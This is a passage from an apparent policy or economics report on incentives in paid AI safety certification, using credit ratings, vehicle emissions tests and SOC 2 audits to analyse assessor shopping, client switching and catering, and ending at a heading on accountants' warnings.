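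When assessors tend to make the same errors, a developer gains less by shopping around, but the certificates can still be wrong. If every assessor shares a blind spot, an unsafe system passes on the first attempt, and hiring a second assessor to check the first won't reveal the problem. Skreta and Veldkamp consider the rival explanation that the rating agencies all made the same mistake, and accept that this probably played some part in the failed ratings.

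A developer may not need to approach assessors to find out what they would pass. *Buying Truth in a Competitive Market* (Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2013) describes how rating agencies published their criteria to be transparent, which let issuers calculate the cheapest bundle of loans that would earn a given grade. An AI developer could similarly adjust its system until it passed a public test, and only then hire the assessor.

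In Bolton and colleagues' model, an issuer with a bad rating reworks the security until part of it just qualifies for a good one, and the only effect is to mislead investors who trust ratings. That conclusion seems too harsh for AI safety. A developer that repairs a fault after a failed test has made its system safer, provided that the repair covers more than the examples in the test.

Shopping for a lenient assessor depends on the developer's freedom to hide bad results. *Believe Only What You See* (Elamin, 2012) points out that in Skreta and Veldkamp's model, a rating that investors request always becomes public, while an issuer can suppress one it requested itself.

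### Where failed clients go

A developer that has published a certificate may need a new one each year or for each new model. Its choice of assessor then depends partly on how the last assessment went.

Suppose two assessors start with half the clients each. Every year the strict one fails 50% of its clients and the lenient one fails 10%. Clients that fail switch to the other assessor, and the rest stay. After one year the strict assessor has kept half of its original 50% share and gained a tenth of its rival's, so it has 25% + 5% = 30% of the market. Its share falls to 22% the next year, then 19%, and settles at about 17%. At that point, the half of its clients that it loses each year equals the tenth of its rival's clients that it gains.

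The share of clients that pass rises from 70% to 83%, even though neither assessor has changed its standard or tried to please anyone. The strict assessor would lose clients at the same rate if it had been failing sound systems by mistake, but in that case the switching would improve the market.

The 17% figure assumes, among other things, that the two assessors charge the same and have room for any client, and that a client's past result doesn't help predict its next one. But real systems differ in quality. Suppose instead that half the clients would pass with either assessor, 40% only with the lenient one, and 10% with neither. The clients that need leniency leave the strict assessor in the first year and never return, while those that fail with both keep switching, so the strict assessor's share drops to 30% and stays there.

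If switching assessors is made harder, so that only half of the failed clients do it, the strict assessor loses clients more slowly, but its share still ends at 17% because the lenient assessor's failed clients are equally reluctant to switch. New clients help the strict assessor more. If a fifth of all clients leave the market each year and newcomers choose at random, its share ends at 26%.

The strict assessor's best chance of attracting clients is for buyers to value its certificates more. A client with a 50% chance of passing the strict test and a 90% chance of passing the lenient one would choose the strict test only if its certificate were worth at least 1.8 times as much. But a client sure to pass both would choose the strict test for any premium that covered the cost of switching. In the version where clients differ in quality, such a premium would attract all the clients that can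 pass both tests and raise the strict assessor's share from 30% to 55%. Buyers might then see a lenient certificate as a sign that its holder had failed elsewhere, as in the model by Farhi and colleagues.

This can happen only if buyers can tell the assessors apart. If several assessors issue the same seal, nobody has a reason to pay more for the strict assessor's. It would also help if buyers could see when a developer changed assessors, because a developer that failed an evaluation would then have more reason to stay and fix the problem. Xu and colleagues remark that in financial auditing, changing auditors is expensive and people often take it as a sign that the company has something to hide.

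### When leniency pays

An assessor that sees clients leave after it fails them may decide to fail fewer clients. This is an example of *catering*, in which an assessor lowers its own standard to win or keep a client.

Suppose an assessor finds that a client's system falls below the standard. Let *G* be the future profit from that client, which the assessor will keep only if it passes the system. Let *V* be the assessor's future profit from all its clients, including this one, and suppose it would lose all of *V* if people discovered the false pass. Let *d* be the chance of discovery.

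If the assessor fails the system, it loses the client and keeps *V* − *G*. If it passes the system, it keeps *V* unless someone finds out, so it can expect (1 − *d*)*V*. Honesty is at least as profitable when

*V* − *G* ≥ (1 − *d*)*V*

which simplifies to

*dV* ≥ *G*

If *V* is $5 million and *G* is $0.5 million, honesty pays when the chance of exposure is at least 10%. If the assessor has one dominant client worth $2 million, *G* rises to $2 million and the chance must be at least 40%.

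An assessor has a financial reason to be honest about a client only if the chance of exposure is at least that client's share of the assessor's future profit. The chance must be at least 1% for an assessor with a hundred equally profitable clients and 50% for one with two. An assessor with a single client expects to earn more by passing it unless exposure is certain.

The longer leniency takes to be exposed, the less an assessor gains from honesty. Suppose the assessor earns $500,000 a year indefinitely and discounts future income at 10% a year, so that $1.10 next year is worth $1 now. Its future profit is then worth $5 million today. If exposure would come only after five years, the assessor would keep the profit from those years, and the rest is worth $3.1 million today. For the dominant client, the chance of exposure needed to make honesty as profitable as leniency therefore rises from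 40% to 64%.

Individual assessors may look even less far ahead than their firm. Elamin cites a US government report in which a rating analyst hoped colleagues would be "wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". The formula also leaves out conscience and legal penalties, which both make honesty more attractive.

An assessor can cater to a client without deliberately lying. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment from 2000 in which auditors tended to distort information to support the opinion their client preferred. An assessor might sincerely conclude that a worrying result was a fluke, and do so more often for its best customers.

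### Trusting buyers and competing assessors

Bolton and colleagues built a fuller model of the same choice, in which an investment is equally likely to be good or bad and a rating agency gets an imperfect private signal about which it is. Issuers pay the agency only for a good rating. If a security with an inflated rating later defaults, investors discover that the agency lied and ignore its ratings from then on. The agency therefore inflates a rating when the fee exceeds what it expects to lose from the damage to its reputation, which is the same condition as *G* > *dV*.

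In the model, some investors are sophisticated and can work out when an agency has a reason to lie, while trusting investors believe every rating. An issuer will pay more for a good rating if more people will believe it, so having more trusting investors increases *G*. When the agency gives everything a good rating, sophisticated investors stop buying at the inflated price and trusting investors buy too much. Bolton and colleagues calculate that this is worse overall than having no rating agency. They also find that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings for issuers that bring large deals or repeat business.

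Competition could let investors abandon a dishonest agency for an honest one, but it also gives the issuer a chance to shop for a better rating. In this model, one honest agency is therefore better than two. Two honest agencies are still better than one that inflates its ratings, a case that can arise in the model when few investors are trusting and a second rating adds little information.

Lo (2012), in *Reputation and Competition among Information Intermediaries*, found another way competition can do harm, in a model where all investors are rational and no issuer shops for ratings. An agency makes most of its profit from rating good firms. Competition reduces that profit, which lowers the value of a good reputation (*V* in the honesty condition), but does not reduce what the agency gains by lying for a bad firm (*G*). Competing agencies therefore lie more often.

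Competition has better effects in other models. Lo cites a 2002 model by Hörner in which competition between sellers improves the quality of their products because disappointed customers can switch to a better seller. When the developer pays for an evaluation, it is the customer who can switch, and failing gives it a reason to. The users of an AI system can punish a lenient assessor only by distrusting its certificates. Competition is more likely to help if those users compare assessors and insist on strict ones.

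Xu and colleagues modelled two competing auditors, one more accurate and more expensive than the other. Competition pushed the more accurate auditor to behave more like its rival and support favourable reports that its own evidence contradicted. But the market's overall accuracy was the same in every outcome they compared, because firms also changed which auditor they used.

### The case for reputation

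Rating agencies reply that cheating would hurt their own business, which depends on their credibility. If investors stop believing an agency's ratings, issuers have no reason to buy them.

Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, turn this into a formal argument. Suppose an agency charges a fee *c* for each rating, and careful research costs it *e*. A careful agency earns *c* − *e* on each rating, period after period. A careless agency skips the research, issues random ratings and earns the whole fee, but at the end of the period everyone can see how the rated firms turned out, and nobody hires it again. Careful work pays if

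(*c* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *β*) > *c*

where *β* is the value today of a dollar in the next period. If *β* is 0.9 and the fee is $100,000, careful work that costs $80,000 leaves a profit of $20,000 a period, worth $200,000 over time. That is twice what the agency could make by cheating once.

If competition cut the profit to $5,000, careful work would be worth only $50,000 and the agency would gain more by cheating. Honest agencies in the model may therefore earn lasting profits without rivals undercutting them, because an agency that charged too little would no longer have a reason to work carefully. A buyer of AI certificates might reasonably worry about an assessor whose fee barely covers its costs.

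Cole and Cooley conclude that ratings can be informative whoever pays for them, and call the concern about issuers paying largely "a distraction". They put more of the blame on regulations that let banks and pension funds hold only highly rated assets. Investors under such rules may prefer inflated ratings, which let them buy riskier assets with higher returns. Cole and Cooley concede that issuers can still hide ratings they don't like. The paper discloses that Cooley had been on the board of managers of Standard & Poor's ratings business and was a consultant to the company.

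The history of bond ratings gives this defence some support. Slides from a Competition Policy International webinar give several reasons why issuer payment caused so little trouble between 1970 and 1999. The agencies cared about their long-run reputations and had thousands of issuers as clients, so one unhappy issuer could not do much harm by leaving. The bonds were also simple, and the issuers' finances were transparent enough for other analysts to spot a bad rating. In other words, *V* and *d* were high and *G* was low.

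Underwriters Laboratories, the US product-safety tester, is an even better example. According to Xu and colleagues, it relied on insurance companies for support until 1935, then became a non-profit company and began to charge the manufacturers whose goods it tested. Manufacturers never gained much power over it. Xu and colleagues suggest that its near monopoly, its culture or enlightened self-interest might explain this. Another possible reason, based on the honesty condition, is that few manufacturers can have mattered much to its income. *Intermediaries Revisited*, by Barnett, reports that in 2009 its mark appeared on products from more than 66,000 manufacturers.

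Exposure can also destroy an entire firm. Bolton and colleagues give the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. A specialist AI evaluator with no other business would have as much to fear from a scandal.

### Where reputation falls short

Cole and Cooley assume that everyone learns each firm's true quality at the end of every period, so a careless agency is almost certain to be exposed. Elamin's model drops that assumption. In one version, nobody can ever check a rating, and the agency never settles into telling the whole truth, however much it values future income. In another, the truth has some chance of coming out each period, and the agency can be fully honest if that chance is high enough and it values future income enough. The honesty condition has the same implication, since no value of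 *V* can make up for a *d* of zero.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, asked when the fear of losing its reputation is enough to keep a rating agency honest. Investors in their model don't know whether the agency is honest or opportunistic, and its reputation is the probability they give to its being honest. They found that this fear is enough only when a large enough share of the agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. When complex products are a major source of income, an opportunistic agency always has some chance of being too lax. Once its reputation is good enough, it inflates every rating, which may happen after it has spent years earning investors' trust.

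Other income helps because it increases *V* without increasing *G*. Suppose the assessor with the $2 million client also expects $15 million of profit from other work, all of which it would lose in a scandal. Its *V* rises from $5 million to $20 million, and the required chance of exposure falls from 40% to 10%.

| Assessor's situation | *G* | *V* | Lowest *d* at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
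| Ordinary client | $0.5 million | $5 million | 10% |
| Dominant client | $2 million | $5 million | 40% |
| Dominant client, exposure after five years | $2 million | $3.1 million | 64% |
| Dominant client, other income also at risk | $2 million | $20 million | 10% |

Elamin doubts that a scandal would destroy the other income. Moody's lost much of its revenue from structured products after the financial crisis, but its revenue from other ratings dipped only slightly and was growing again from 2008. If the same is true in AI, a large accounting or testing company might lose its AI business after a false pass but keep the rest. *V* should include only the income the company would lose.

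Elamin also argues that Mathis and colleagues overstate how well reputation keeps an agency honest. In their basic model, bad projects always default, so every lie is exposed. When they changed the model so that a default no longer proved that the agency had lied, the agency always lied.

A well-established certifier may lose little even when its leniency is clearly exposed. Barnett argues that users can't easily replace it, because switching takes effort and a new certifier needs years to build a reputation. The established certifier can therefore let its quality slip to the point where users would rather risk trying a rival, check the products themselves or leave the market. The same barrier protects the profits that give it a reason to be careful, so Barnett expects it to be somewhat lax but not worthless.

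### Rare harms, few clients and unclear standards

How well reputation can discipline an AI assessor depends partly on what it certifies. Anyone with access to a released model can try to get around its safeguards, so an assessor that wrongly praised them may be exposed within days, but a false assurance about a rare hazard could go unnoticed for years. Suppose an unsafe system has a 2% chance each year of causing visible harm, stays in use for three years, and people trace the harm to the assessor's mistake half the time. The chance of exposure is about 3%. The assessor would need $17 million of future profit at stake to resist a client worth $0.5 million, and $68 million to resist one worth $2 million.

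Rare harms also make it hard for a strict assessor to build a reputation. If it correctly fails a system with a 6% chance of causing harm and the developer releases the system anyway, there is a 94% chance that nothing visible goes wrong and the assessor looks alarmist. VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings* makes the general point that concern for reputation is not the same as concern for reliability. An assessor that wants to appear competent may find it safer to agree with the prevailing view of a popular model.

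The small number of large AI developers raises *G*. If an assessor worked only for the six companies that promised to hire auditors, and each accounted for the same share of its profit, the chance of exposure would have to be at least 17% to keep the assessor honest. A developer that hired the assessor for every new model could easily account for more than a sixth of its profit.

On the other hand, *G* includes only the profit that the client would take away after a failure. If few assessors have the skill and security clearance to examine frontier models, a developer that must hire one by a deadline can't leave so easily. A shortage of assessors would partly protect their independence, although the shortage might not last once the business became profitable.

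Unclear standards make all three routes easier. Honest assessors can reach a wider range of verdicts, which helps a developer that shops around for a lenient assessor. A developer that switches assessors can plausibly say that it prefers the new one's methods. An assessor that caters to developers can defend itself after an accident by saying that the system met the standard as most people understood it at the time. Elamin quotes a study of mortgage securities that found it very hard to tell a bad rating from bad luck.

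*V* is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate for AI. A young evaluator in a growing market may expect much larger profits later, which gives it a strong reason to protect its reputation. But it may also be short of money and unsure of surviving the year, so that future profits count for little. In *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, Bar-Isaac and Shapiro argue that the value of a rating agency's reputation varies with the economy because fees, default rates and competition for analysts do. Bolton and colleagues expect more ratings inflation in booms, when failures are rarer and more investors are trusting.

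*V* also depends on why people want certificates. A hospital that uses a certificate to choose between two diagnostic systems has a reason to care whether the assessor is accurate, but one that needs it only to satisfy a purchasing rule may be content with any assessor the rule accepts. If most demand came from such rules, an assessor could lose its reputation for accuracy and keep nearly all its clients.

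## Evidence from credit ratings and vehicle inspections

Bond issuers pay for their own credit ratings, and car owners in many US states pay private garages to run the emissions tests their cars must pass. Researchers have plenty of records from both markets, but high ratings and pass rates do not prove leniency, because the bonds may be sound and the cars clean. Researchers therefore look for cases where the assessor's incentives change but the quality of the bonds or cars does not.

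### S&P changes who pays

John Moody published the first ratings of corporate securities in a 1909 book about railroad bonds. Rating agencies at first charged the people who used their ratings, which worked only as long as those customers did not share them. The agencies switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, which coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, according to a remark quoted in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011). By 2008, Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged corporate issuers at least $67,500 and usually up to 0.0425% of the bond's value, or $425,000 on a $1 billion bond.

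Moody's began charging issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Safer bonds would not explain this change, because Moody's ratings would also have risen.

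The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. This increase saved the issuer an estimated $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, which Jiang and colleagues used as signs of a greater conflict of interest.

The main weakness is that only one agency switched, and only once. Anything else that changed at S&P in those years could look like an effect of the new fees. Higher ratings are also not necessarily less accurate, since S&P may have been too strict when investors paid. But if S&P had been correcting for being too strict in general, its ratings of the other bonds should have risen too.

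Default records are a better guide to accuracy. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with a longer relationship with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms but did not default less often. Investors partly recognized this and paid less for these firms' bonds. Agencies may have become more lenient towards long-standing clients, or the clients may have learned what to tell them.

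### A third agency enters

Moody's and S&P dominated corporate bond ratings until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of the ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others, which let Becker and Milbourn test whether competition from Fitch made Moody's and S&P's ratings more accurate. They studied ratings from 1995 to 2006, controlling for lasting differences between industries and for trends common to all of them.

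The two older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch gained market share. A 14-percentage-point increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each firm only with itself over time, the proportion fell to one in nine and the result was only weakly significant.

The ratings also became less informative. In industries where Fitch had a small share, firms with a speculative ("junk") rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms with an investment-grade rating. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Bond prices also followed the ratings less closely.

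Shopping is an unlikely explanation because Moody's and S&P rate nearly every corporate bond sold publicly in the US, even if the issuer refuses to pay. An issuer can add a Fitch rating but can't hide the other two. Becker and Milbourn conclude that competition reduced the future profits that had made a good reputation worth protecting. The agencies could have responded by favouring issuers or by spending less on research. Favouritism fits the evidence better, because ratings rose more for heavily indebted firms, which have the most to gain from a good rating.

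But Fitch chose where to expand, and it may have chosen industries that differed in other ways. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that it grew faster where borrowing or profits were rising. They also found that firms were no harder to judge in industries where Fitch was stronger, since their accounts predicted default just as well. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined the data with further controls for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Whether Fitch's growth inflated corporate ratings is therefore still in dispute.

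### Two top ratings for the same deal

Issuers can shop for ratings more easily with structured products because they control the information an agency needs to rate them. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) studied 2,790 collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) issued between 1997 and 2007. A CDO is a structured product that divides the claims on its loans or bonds into layers called tranches. The safest tranches are the last to lose money and normally received the top rating, AAA.

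If agencies keep to their own standards and issuers only shop among them, deals with two AAA ratings should be safer than deals with only one. But investors learn little from the second rating if an agency lowers its standard to match a rival. Deals rated AAA by only one of Moody's and S&P did better than deals rated AAA by both. Their odds of an "event of default", such as a missed payment or a failed financial test, were 0.37 times as high, after controls for the year, the type of collateral and the initial yield. Investors nevertheless seem to have believed in the second rating, because they accepted slightly lower yields on deals with both.

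Griffin and colleagues collected both agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs to see how the second rating came about. The agencies' estimates of the underlying loans' default risk differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how correlated the defaults would be differed by 57%. These differences should have produced AAA tranches of different sizes. But in the larger sample, when both agencies rated a tranche and one gave it AAA, the other nearly always did too.

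The agencies reached agreement by adjusting their models' results. When Moody's model allowed a AAA tranche 10 percentage points larger than S&P's model did, S&P allowed about 7 points more than its own model supported. When S&P's model allowed the larger tranche, Moody's added about 3.5 points. An adjustment can be legitimate, for example if a CDO has an unusually good manager. But deals with larger upward adjustments later suffered larger downgrades, which suggests that the models' original results were more accurate than the adjusted ones.

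This is good evidence of catering, though not conclusive. Only 11% of the deals had a single rating from Moody's or S&P, and those deals may have been unusual in ways the controls missed. S&P also moved its ratings towards Moody's model when its own model was more generous, which pressure to be lenient does not explain. Griffin and colleagues suggest that banks often designed deals to fit Moody's model, which would produce the same pattern.

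The earlier *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), by Benmelech and Dlugosz, found more support for ratings shopping. It reports that agencies were more likely to downgrade tranches with only one rating, as one would expect if the issuer had failed to get a second. Griffin and colleagues attribute the difference in findings partly to timing, since the earlier data ended in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades. The earlier study also looked at the securities inside CDOs instead of the CDOs themselves.

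When issuers shop around for ratings, agencies also come under pressure to give them what they want. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, told the US inquiry into the financial crisis that he had refused to rate just one CDO, which was particularly questionable. The banker took it to another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

### Where competition or reputation helped

Competition has sometimes improved ratings. Becker and Milbourn cite a 2008 study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips of what happened when S&P began rating insurance companies, a market with one established agency, A.M. Best. The study found that ratings became more informative, but this conclusion depends on the researchers' own model of what each insurer's rating should have been. Griffin and colleagues cite Xia's finding that S&P's corporate ratings improved in response to competition from Egan-Jones,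 an agency that investors pay. The improvement was greatest for firms that outsiders find hard to assess.

Egan-Jones gains nothing by pleasing issuers, and investors can compare its ratings with S&P's. Fitch competed with S&P for fees from the same issuers. This difference may explain why Egan-Jones seems to have improved S&P's ratings, while Fitch may have made them worse.

A study of government bonds from 2000 to 2016, *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality?*, also found that the effect of competition depends on the rival. Ratings by S&P and Moody's rose after Fitch gained market share and fell after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained it. DBRS itself appears to have been fairly lenient to win business. Stronger regulatory pressure made agencies less likely to inflate ratings.

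Reputation can also be enough to keep agencies honest for a time. Covitz and Harrison, whom Becker and Milbourn cite, studied Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002, when Fitch was still small in many industries. They concluded that concern for reputation outweighed any conflict of interest. Competition seems to help among stock analysts. Their forecasts are short-term, so mistakes show up quickly, whereas a bond rating may take ten or twenty years to prove right or wrong. The investors who use analysts' advice also pay for it indirectly.

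### Issuer fees or government licences?

Some economists, including Cole and Cooley, blame regulation more than issuer fees. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave certain agencies' ratings an official role in its rules and made it harder for new agencies to compete. As a result, an issuer may need an approved agency's rating even if nobody believes it.

*Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) compared firms that received the same rating before and after the SEC's action. Those rated afterwards were more likely to default, especially if they were small and so less visible to outsiders. The published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, adds that firms rated Baa, the lowest investment grade on Moody's scale, became 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade.

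Moody's had been charging issuers for five years by 1975, so its change of payer does not easily explain this decline. However, the economy also changed between the earlier and later years, which could also explain it. Jiang and colleagues found that S&P's ratings caught up with Moody's after S&P changed its fees. The SEC's rules can't readily explain this, because they applied to both agencies. Together, the two studies suggest that issuer fees and official approval each made ratings more generous.

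Investors who pay for ratings may also want inflated ones. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds that offered higher yields. This fits Cole and Cooley's argument about investors bound by rating rules, and Fazeli also blames the rules, regardless of who pays the agency. Even with this bias, investor payment could be an improvement. Griffin and colleagues cite one study that found Egan-Jones's ratings superior and another that found issuer-paid ratings less accurate and slower to change.

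The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that issuer payment produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that even among mortgage securities and CDOs in the financial crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. This shows that the agencies could rank risks, but they could have ranked them correctly while rating everything too highly. For example, if 10% of AAA securities and 30% of BBB securities defaulted, the order would be right, but investors who bought AAA for safety would still have been misled.

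Ratings can be useful without an official role. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) studied Moody's first ratings in 1909, which had no regulatory force and relied largely on public information. When a bond's rating was lower than its market price implied, its yield rose. Investors were using the ratings to judge risk, and an agency whose customers use its ratings this way has a reputation to protect.

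### California's emissions tests

A garage that inspects cars can earn money by failing a car and repairing it, but the owner wants a pass and may go elsewhere next time if the car fails. Hubbard (1998), in *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, found that California inspectors generally did what owners wanted. They could help a car pass by warming it up before measuring its exhaust or by checking its emissions equipment less strictly.

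For comparison, state officials tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside, with no penalty for failing. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, puts the failure rate at about 40% in these tests and 20% at private garages for comparable cars. If the officials were right and the garages erred only by being lenient, the garages passed about half of the cars that should have failed.

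Some of the difference could be real, because an owner who expects a test can have the car repaired beforehand. Hubbard's other comparisons suggest that incentives mattered too. Newer cars under warranty, which cost their owners nothing to repair, failed as often at dealers as in the state's tests. Chain stores failed more cars than independent garages did. Garages with many inspectors, where each inspector personally gains less from bringing a customer back, failed more cars than those with few.

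*Discretion and manipulation by experts* (Pierce and Snyder, 2012) found clearer evidence of leniency when a state tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the cars that the new limits should have put at risk of failing passed immediately, an improvement too sudden for legitimate repairs to explain.

Customers rewarded lenient garages. Hubbard found they were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Over the long run, failing one more car a month cost a garage an average of $97.69 in monthly inspection revenue and $46.71 in profit. An earlier working paper, *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, puts the loss for an independent garage at 5.6 inspections a month, far more than the one customer whose car it had failed.

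Garages' failure rates were not public, but customers behaved as if they had learned about a few other people's results. They rarely sought an immediate second opinion. More than 90% of cars that failed were retested at the same garage, usually on the same day. Customers who switched garages mostly did so when the next regular test was due.

### Nearby rivals in New York

In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined whether garages with more competitors nearby pass more cars. Their data cover 28 million tests at 11,423 sites in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price.

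The valuable part of the business was future repairs. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost an estimated $2,200 a year, and about half of such revenue is typically gross profit. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year. Repair work for the same customer adds to both *G* and *V* in the earlier condition for honesty, *dV* ≥ *G*, which makes honesty harder to sustain.

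Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised the chance of a pass by about 0.09 percentage points, after controls for the car's make, model, age and mileage and for the area. Only 7% of cars failed, so this amounts to a little over 1% fewer failures. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

Bennett and colleagues used several comparisons to check whether cars in busy areas were simply cleaner. Some sites tested only their own fleet, such as a city's or a utility's, and had no customers to lose. Their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Competition also did not raise the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages.

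The test's rules also allowed a comparison between older and newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored faults and turn off its warning light, but this also resets several "readiness" indicators, which come back only after a good deal of driving. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators still unset, and newer cars with only one, so the trick worked better on the older cars. Each rival station nearby raised the older cars' pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer cars.

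The effect vanished under the stricter rule, so better car maintenance by owners in busy areas probably does not explain it. However, newer cars fail less often, which gives a lenient garage fewer failures to overlook. The result still suggests that assessors find it harder to favour clients when a test leaves less to their discretion.

New garages responded most strongly to competition. Each nearby rival raised their pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for established garages. New garages with no rivals, however, had a lower pass rate than established ones. About 40% of new garages stopped testing within a year. These results suggest that, for a new AI evaluator, the need to win clients quickly can outweigh the hope of building a reputation for strictness.

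Garages choose their locations, so the New York study's controls and comparisons make other explanations less likely but do not rule them out. The study also measures only the leniency that varies with competition. If every garage had passed half of all faulty cars regardless of its rivals, the study would have found no effect. Leniency was also illegal. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some undercover. Based on these audits and on complaints, it revoked 66 inspection licences and suspended 109.

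### Shopping, switching and catering in the data

Shopping is the hardest of the three to detect because the unfavourable verdicts are usually missing from the records. Before reforms in 2010, a bank could pay a small fee to end its contract with a rating agency and keep the rating hidden. Researchers can detect switching by following the same client over time, which is possible with cars. To detect catering, they need to see an assessor treat similar cases differently when its incentives change.

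| Study | Shopping | Switching | Catering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Likely, after the payer changed |
| Becker and Milbourn | Unlikely | Not measured | Possible, or less careful research |
| *Credit Rating Crisis* | Suggested by single ratings | Not measured | Not measured |
| Griffin and colleagues | Not enough to explain the results | Not measured | Likely |
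| Hubbard | Rare after a failure | Found | Likely |
| Bennett and colleagues | Not measured | Found | Likely |

The evidence for catering is therefore stronger than the evidence for shopping, and comes from two very different markets. None of these researchers could assign assessors or payers at random, but an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did so.

AI developers, like bond issuers and car owners, can choose their assessor, and the people who rely on the verdict can't easily check it. AI evaluation involves more judgement than an emissions test, and in that respect is closer to rating a CDO.

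But AI evaluation doesn't yet produce the records that made these studies possible. A simple comparison of two groups of cars would need about 1.3 million tests in each group to detect an effect as small as New York's 0.09 percentage points. Even a large difference between AI assessors, such as pass rates of 70% and 85%, would take about 120 comparable assessments in each group to detect reliably. The evaluations in developers' system cards are of many kinds, and developers ran most of them in-house.

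Researchers were also able to compare credit ratings with later defaults, and California garages' inspection results with roadside tests. Rare AI harms provide few outcomes to compare with assessments, and no regulator routinely retests a random sample of certified AI systems. Lenient AI assessors could therefore be as common as lenient garages without anyone being able to show it, except where outsiders can find faults by probing a released model.

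## When a platform supplies the auditor: SOC 2 security reports

Software companies that need a security report called SOC 2 often let a marketplace operator find an assessor for them, whereas bond issuers and car owners choose their own. Desai describes a joint offering that combines the SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, so the way companies buy SOC 2 reports matters for AI certificates too.

### What a SOC 2 report is for

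A hospital that stores patient records with a software supplier can't easily inspect the supplier's security. It can instead ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion of the supplier's controls, such as the rules on who may see customer data. SOC (System and Organization Controls) reports date from 2011 and follow standards set by the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that a SOC 2 report can cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. Only a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can sign one.

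Many suppliers want the report because a customer's contract requires it. *While tech week talks AI, Scytale is talking about what’s actually killing* (Constantin, 2026) describes New York billboards on which a seller of compliance software warned start-ups that a prospective customer had just asked for SOC 2 and they didn't have it. This is advertising, but it suggests what the sellers think their customers worry about. A supplier about to lose a sale needs a report soon, and may care less about how thorough the examination was.

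### The referral chain

The supplier pays a compliance platform to help it prepare for the SOC 2 examination. The platform's software connects to the supplier's systems and collects evidence in one place, so the supplier doesn't have to send an accountant dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets. Most platforms can't sign the report because they aren't CPA firms, so some refer the supplier to an accounting firm in their network, which examines the evidence and signs the report. According to the Journal of Accountancy, there are now dozens of platforms, and the firms in their networks are often small and sometimes have operations overseas.

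A client that buys one report a year learns almost nothing about which audit firms are strict, while the platform sees the result of every examination in its network. By the earlier estimate, it takes about 120 comparable assessments by each audit firm to tell a pass rate of 70% from one of 85%. A platform with a thousand clients could have those within a year, and could use them to drop either careless firms or strict ones.

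A platform could also favour lenient firms without looking at pass rates. Suppose one firm spends 60 hours on an examination and takes eight weeks, and another spends 15 hours and takes two. A platform that promises a report within a month can use only the faster firm. The client loses nothing if that firm is faster because it has better software, but if it simply tests less, the platform has selected a lenient assessor on delivery time alone. Price can have the same effect when the platform sells its software and the examination as a package, because a cheaper auditor lets it keep more profit or undercut other platforms.

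Referrals also remove a protection that assessors with many small clients usually have. Under the earlier honesty condition, an accounting firm with 200 equally profitable clients needs only a 0.5% chance of exposure to have a financial reason to be honest. Now suppose 160 of the 200 came from one platform, and that an unfavourable report on any of them would add 5 percentage points to the chance that the platform takes all its business elsewhere. An unfavourable report would then cost the firm, on average, 0.5% of its profit from that client and another 4% from the platform's other clients, so the required chance of exposure rises to about 4.5%. If the platform were certain to leave, the required chance would be 80%, and the firm would be in nearly the same position as an assessor with one client.

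A platform has its own reputation to protect, and if customers often rejected its clients' reports, it would have to find better auditors. Whether customers reject reports depends on whether they read them.

### The accountants' warning

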